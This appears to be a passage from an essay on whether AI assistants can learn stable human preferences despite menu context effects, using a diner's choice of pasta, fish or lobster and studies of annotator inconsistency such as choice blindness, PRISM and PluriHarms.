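Infante and colleagues do not object to a more modest practice, which they call regularisation. A doctor treating an unconscious patient may have only the patient's inconsistent answers to a survey about health risks. The doctor can fit a consistent model to those answers and act on it without claiming to have found the patient's true preferences. Similarly, an assistant could use a price weight of −2.5 for every menu because it needs some number. The weight would then be a setting that the diner should be able to change.

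### Menus that rightly change the choice

Even someone with settled values may have good reason to choose differently from different menus. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Amartya Sen describes a guest who politely leaves the last apple in the basket but would take one if there were two. Politeness might explain the diner's choices too. If a friend is paying, the diner may want to avoid the most expensive dish, which is the fish when the menu has only pasta and fish, but the lobster when it has all three. In that case, an assistant that removed the menu's influence would also ignore the diner's wish to be polite.

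One reply is to describe the options more fully, so that taking the last apple and taking one of two apples count as different options, which a fixed utility can rank differently. But any context effect can be explained away like this. "Fish next to a lobster" could count as a different option from "fish", and then there would be no context effect left to remove from the person's preferences. Someone has to decide which differences between menus may matter, because the record of choices doesn't determine this.

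Emir Kamenica's *Contextual Inference in Markets* (2008) also shows how rational buyers who are unsure what suits them can learn from the range of products a firm decides to sell. A restaurant with a $100 lobster may have a better kitchen, which probably matters more for fish than for pasta. Suppose the diner's price weight is fixed at −2.5, so they choose the fish if they expect it to be more than 2.5 points better than the pasta. They will then switch to the fish if the lobster raises the fish's expected quality from 7 to 7.6. In a linear context logit fitted to the listed ratings, this switch would appear as a weaker dislike of high prices.

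This objection doesn't rule out a latent utility, because only the diner's beliefs have changed. But removing the lobster's influence could discard useful information, so the assistant should instead order using the best information it has. If it already knows from reviews how good the kitchen is, the lobster adds no information. An experimenter could test the explanation by giving diners reliable ratings of each dish and checking whether the lobster still affects their choices.

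### Respecting only the choices that no menu reverses

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to act for people without assuming a latent utility. As Infante and colleagues describe it, a planner respects a person's preference between two options only if changes in the circumstances of the choice don't reverse it. If they do, the planner has to accept the ambiguity.

If the diner's most likely order on each menu counts as the choice, the assistant can rule out the lobster, which is never the most likely order. It can't rank pasta against fish, because the diner usually picks pasta when the menu has two dishes and fish when it has three. Taken literally, the criterion can't rank any options under a logit, because every option has some chance of being chosen on every menu.

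Bernheim and Rangel suggest discarding choices made when something impaired the person's attention or reasoning, so that more options can be ranked. But discarding hasty choices may replace one context effect with another. Liu and Trueblood's *The Effect of Preference Learning on Context Effects in Multi-alternative, Multi-attribute Choice* sorts choices by how long people took. In its second and third experiments, an inferior decoy made people less likely to choose the similar, better option when they answered fastest, but more likely when they took longer, which is the standard attraction effect. Keeping only the slow choices would leave that effect in the data.

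*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* presents the underlying conflict as an impossibility result. Two of its axioms are normative context-independence (what is good for a person is the same in every context) and consumer sovereignty (the person's own choices are authoritative). If all the diner's choices are authoritative, pasta is better than fish and fish is better than pasta, so the assistant has to either overrule one of the choices or accept that what is good for the diner depends on the menu.

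### Whether acting for people means satisfying their preferences

Hausman supports purification but doesn't think that satisfying preferences, even purified ones, is what makes a life go well. He thinks preferences are usually good evidence about well-being because people tend to know what is good for them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise. The distinction rarely matters when an assistant helps someone choose dinner, because the assistant seldom has better evidence about what is good for the diner than the diner's own preferences. It matters more if the diner is allergic to fish and only the assistant knows.

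Robert Sugden objects that people who know their choices depend on context may still want others to respect those choices. A diner might say, "I know the lobster on the menu makes me spend more, but order what I would have ordered." An assistant that insisted on pasta would be putting a theory about the diner ahead of the diner's instructions. This objection is weaker when a seller has designed the menu to exploit the effect and the diner doesn't know it.

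### What people learn from experience

If context effects arise because people don't yet know what they like, experience should reduce them. Liu and Trueblood tested this with paid counting jobs. One job was to count four sets of 12 shapes, and another was to count three sets of 16. People who had only read the descriptions chose the first job, which had more tasks but easier ones, 51% of the time. When they then had to do the jobs they chose, that share fell to about 34%. They seem to have learned that they minded extra tasks more than extra shapes, so an assistant trained on their earlier choices would have had the wrong weights.

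Liu and Trueblood also added a third job that was either easier and longer than both of the others, or harder and shorter. They report that a job became less popular when the third job made it the middle option, the reverse of the usual compromise effect, and that this continued after people had experience of the work. They suggest that people learn stable weights, but that a separate process of comparing the options still shifts their choices.

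The choices of people who had done the jobs from the start suggest a simpler explanation:

| Job's position on the menu | Easier, longer job added | Harder, shorter job added |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest shapes per task | 27% | 29% |
| Middle | 17% | 20% |
| Fewest tasks | 56% | 52% |

The shares for each position are almost the same on both menus. Someone who always wants the fewest tasks picks the 16-shape job when the new job is longer, and the new job when it is shorter. A mixture of people with different fixed weights is therefore enough to explain why the share choosing the 16-shape job falls from 56% to 20%. The reversed attraction effects were much smaller, and some of them could come from the decoy taking a few choices from the job it resembled.

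### Choices people fail to recognise

If annotators construct their preferences on the spot, a developer may be trying to recover weights that didn't exist before the question.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested for choice blindness, the failure to notice that one's choice has been swapped for another option. Fifty people compared pairs of AI responses and picked the better one. Four times per person, the next page presented the response they had rejected as their choice and asked them to justify it. They detected 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 people missed all four. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the rejected response, which said that Lucifer was a planet.

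This shows that people can give reasons for a choice they didn't make, but not that their original choice was arbitrary, because the swap came afterwards and nobody repeated the comparison. People may have forgotten which of two unfamiliar texts they had preferred, and some of their justifications fitted the original response better than the swapped-in one. Wu also didn't vary the options on offer, so the result doesn't directly show whether the options change the weights. Earlier studies that Wu cites cast more doubt on the idea of a fixed utility. In one, people's false beliefs about which face they had chosen influenced their later choices.

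Wu also flipped a random share of the labels in a preference dataset. Flipping 16% for a small reward model, or 33% for a larger one, halved the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses. Accuracy changed much less, falling by 0.9 percentage points when Wu flipped 10%. In a model with weights on features, random flips mostly shrink all the weights together, so they do less harm than a context effect that always shifts them in the same direction.

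### The same question on another day

In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone had given identical responses scores at least 15 points apart. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 57% of the cases as non-attitudes, meaning that the person had no real preference to report, and 32% as constructed preferences. These percentages cover only the inconsistent cases, so they don't show that most ratings are meaningless.

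In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, annotators' ratings of two prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the rest, and leaving out the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Adding more annotators of the same kind wouldn't remove such a bias. But the 13-point gap doesn't show whose ratings are right, since the consistent annotators may just be stricter.

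These ratings don't isolate the effect of the menu either. PRISM users often score several chatbots' answers side by side, so some of the large swings could come from the other answers on the screen. Those swings would be context effects, and the person might still have a real preference on each occasion. Checking this would require comparing the sets of answers each person saw.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues followed 404 people through three to five sessions over up to two weeks. In each session, people chose 60 times which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated comparison 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the comparison involved many trade-offs.

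Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session. Some people came to rely more on the features that mattered most to them, while other people's weights kept changing. Models trained on the people with the least stable answers and weights made more mistakes, and in three of four tests their predictions got worse over time.

That is evidence that some people's weights drift, but the size of the drift is hard to judge. Sixty choices are not many for estimating eight weights, so the estimates would vary between sessions even if a person's real weights stayed the same. The measure of changing feature importance adds up the squared changes from one session to the next, so it can only rise, even if the changes are only noise. The growing errors are better evidence of real change.

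All the kidney choices were between two patients, so the study can't show how weights depend on the menu. But it does add another difficulty, because even on a fixed menu the developer has to decide whether to use last week's weights or today's. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow a change that comes from reflection but not one that comes from tiredness. The developer often can't tell these apart from the choices alone, since considering fewer features could be a sign of either.

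### Serving the reasons behind a preference

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that AI developers should stop treating preferences as the target. A preference ranks one option above another without giving the reason. In their account, people first evaluate options by separate standards, such as how good a dish tastes and whether they can afford it. They then weigh those evaluations against one another, in a way that depends on the situation, and decide. Some options may remain unranked because nothing determines how to compare them. A utility function hides all this because it gives only one number per option.

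Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, which society would have to agree on. It would admit uncertainty about what the person values and avoid assuming that preferences in one setting apply in another. When a choice is hard, it would help the person make an informed decision without pretending to know the answer. It would also respect other people's interests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that much training on human feedback already works this way, since annotators usually judge whether a response is helpful or harmless, not whether they would personally like to receive it.

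An assistant still needs to learn weights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single reward function can be adequate for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade cost against quality. Ordering dinner is a similar task, and a good assistant has to learn what the diner likes. People also make the judgements about what counts as a good assistant, so those judgements may depend on wording and context as much as any other rating.

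Their approach helps most when different reasons could explain the same choices. If the diner is sticking to a weekly budget, $10 is worth the same whatever else the restaurant serves, so having lobster on the menu shouldn't change the diner's order from pasta to fish. If a friend is paying and the diner wants to avoid the most expensive dish, the fish is the right order tonight, and the pasta is right when the lobster sells out. The assistant can't tell from the orders which reason a diner has, so it has to ask why the price matters. The answer may be unreliable, though, since Wu's participants readily gave reasons for choices they had never made.
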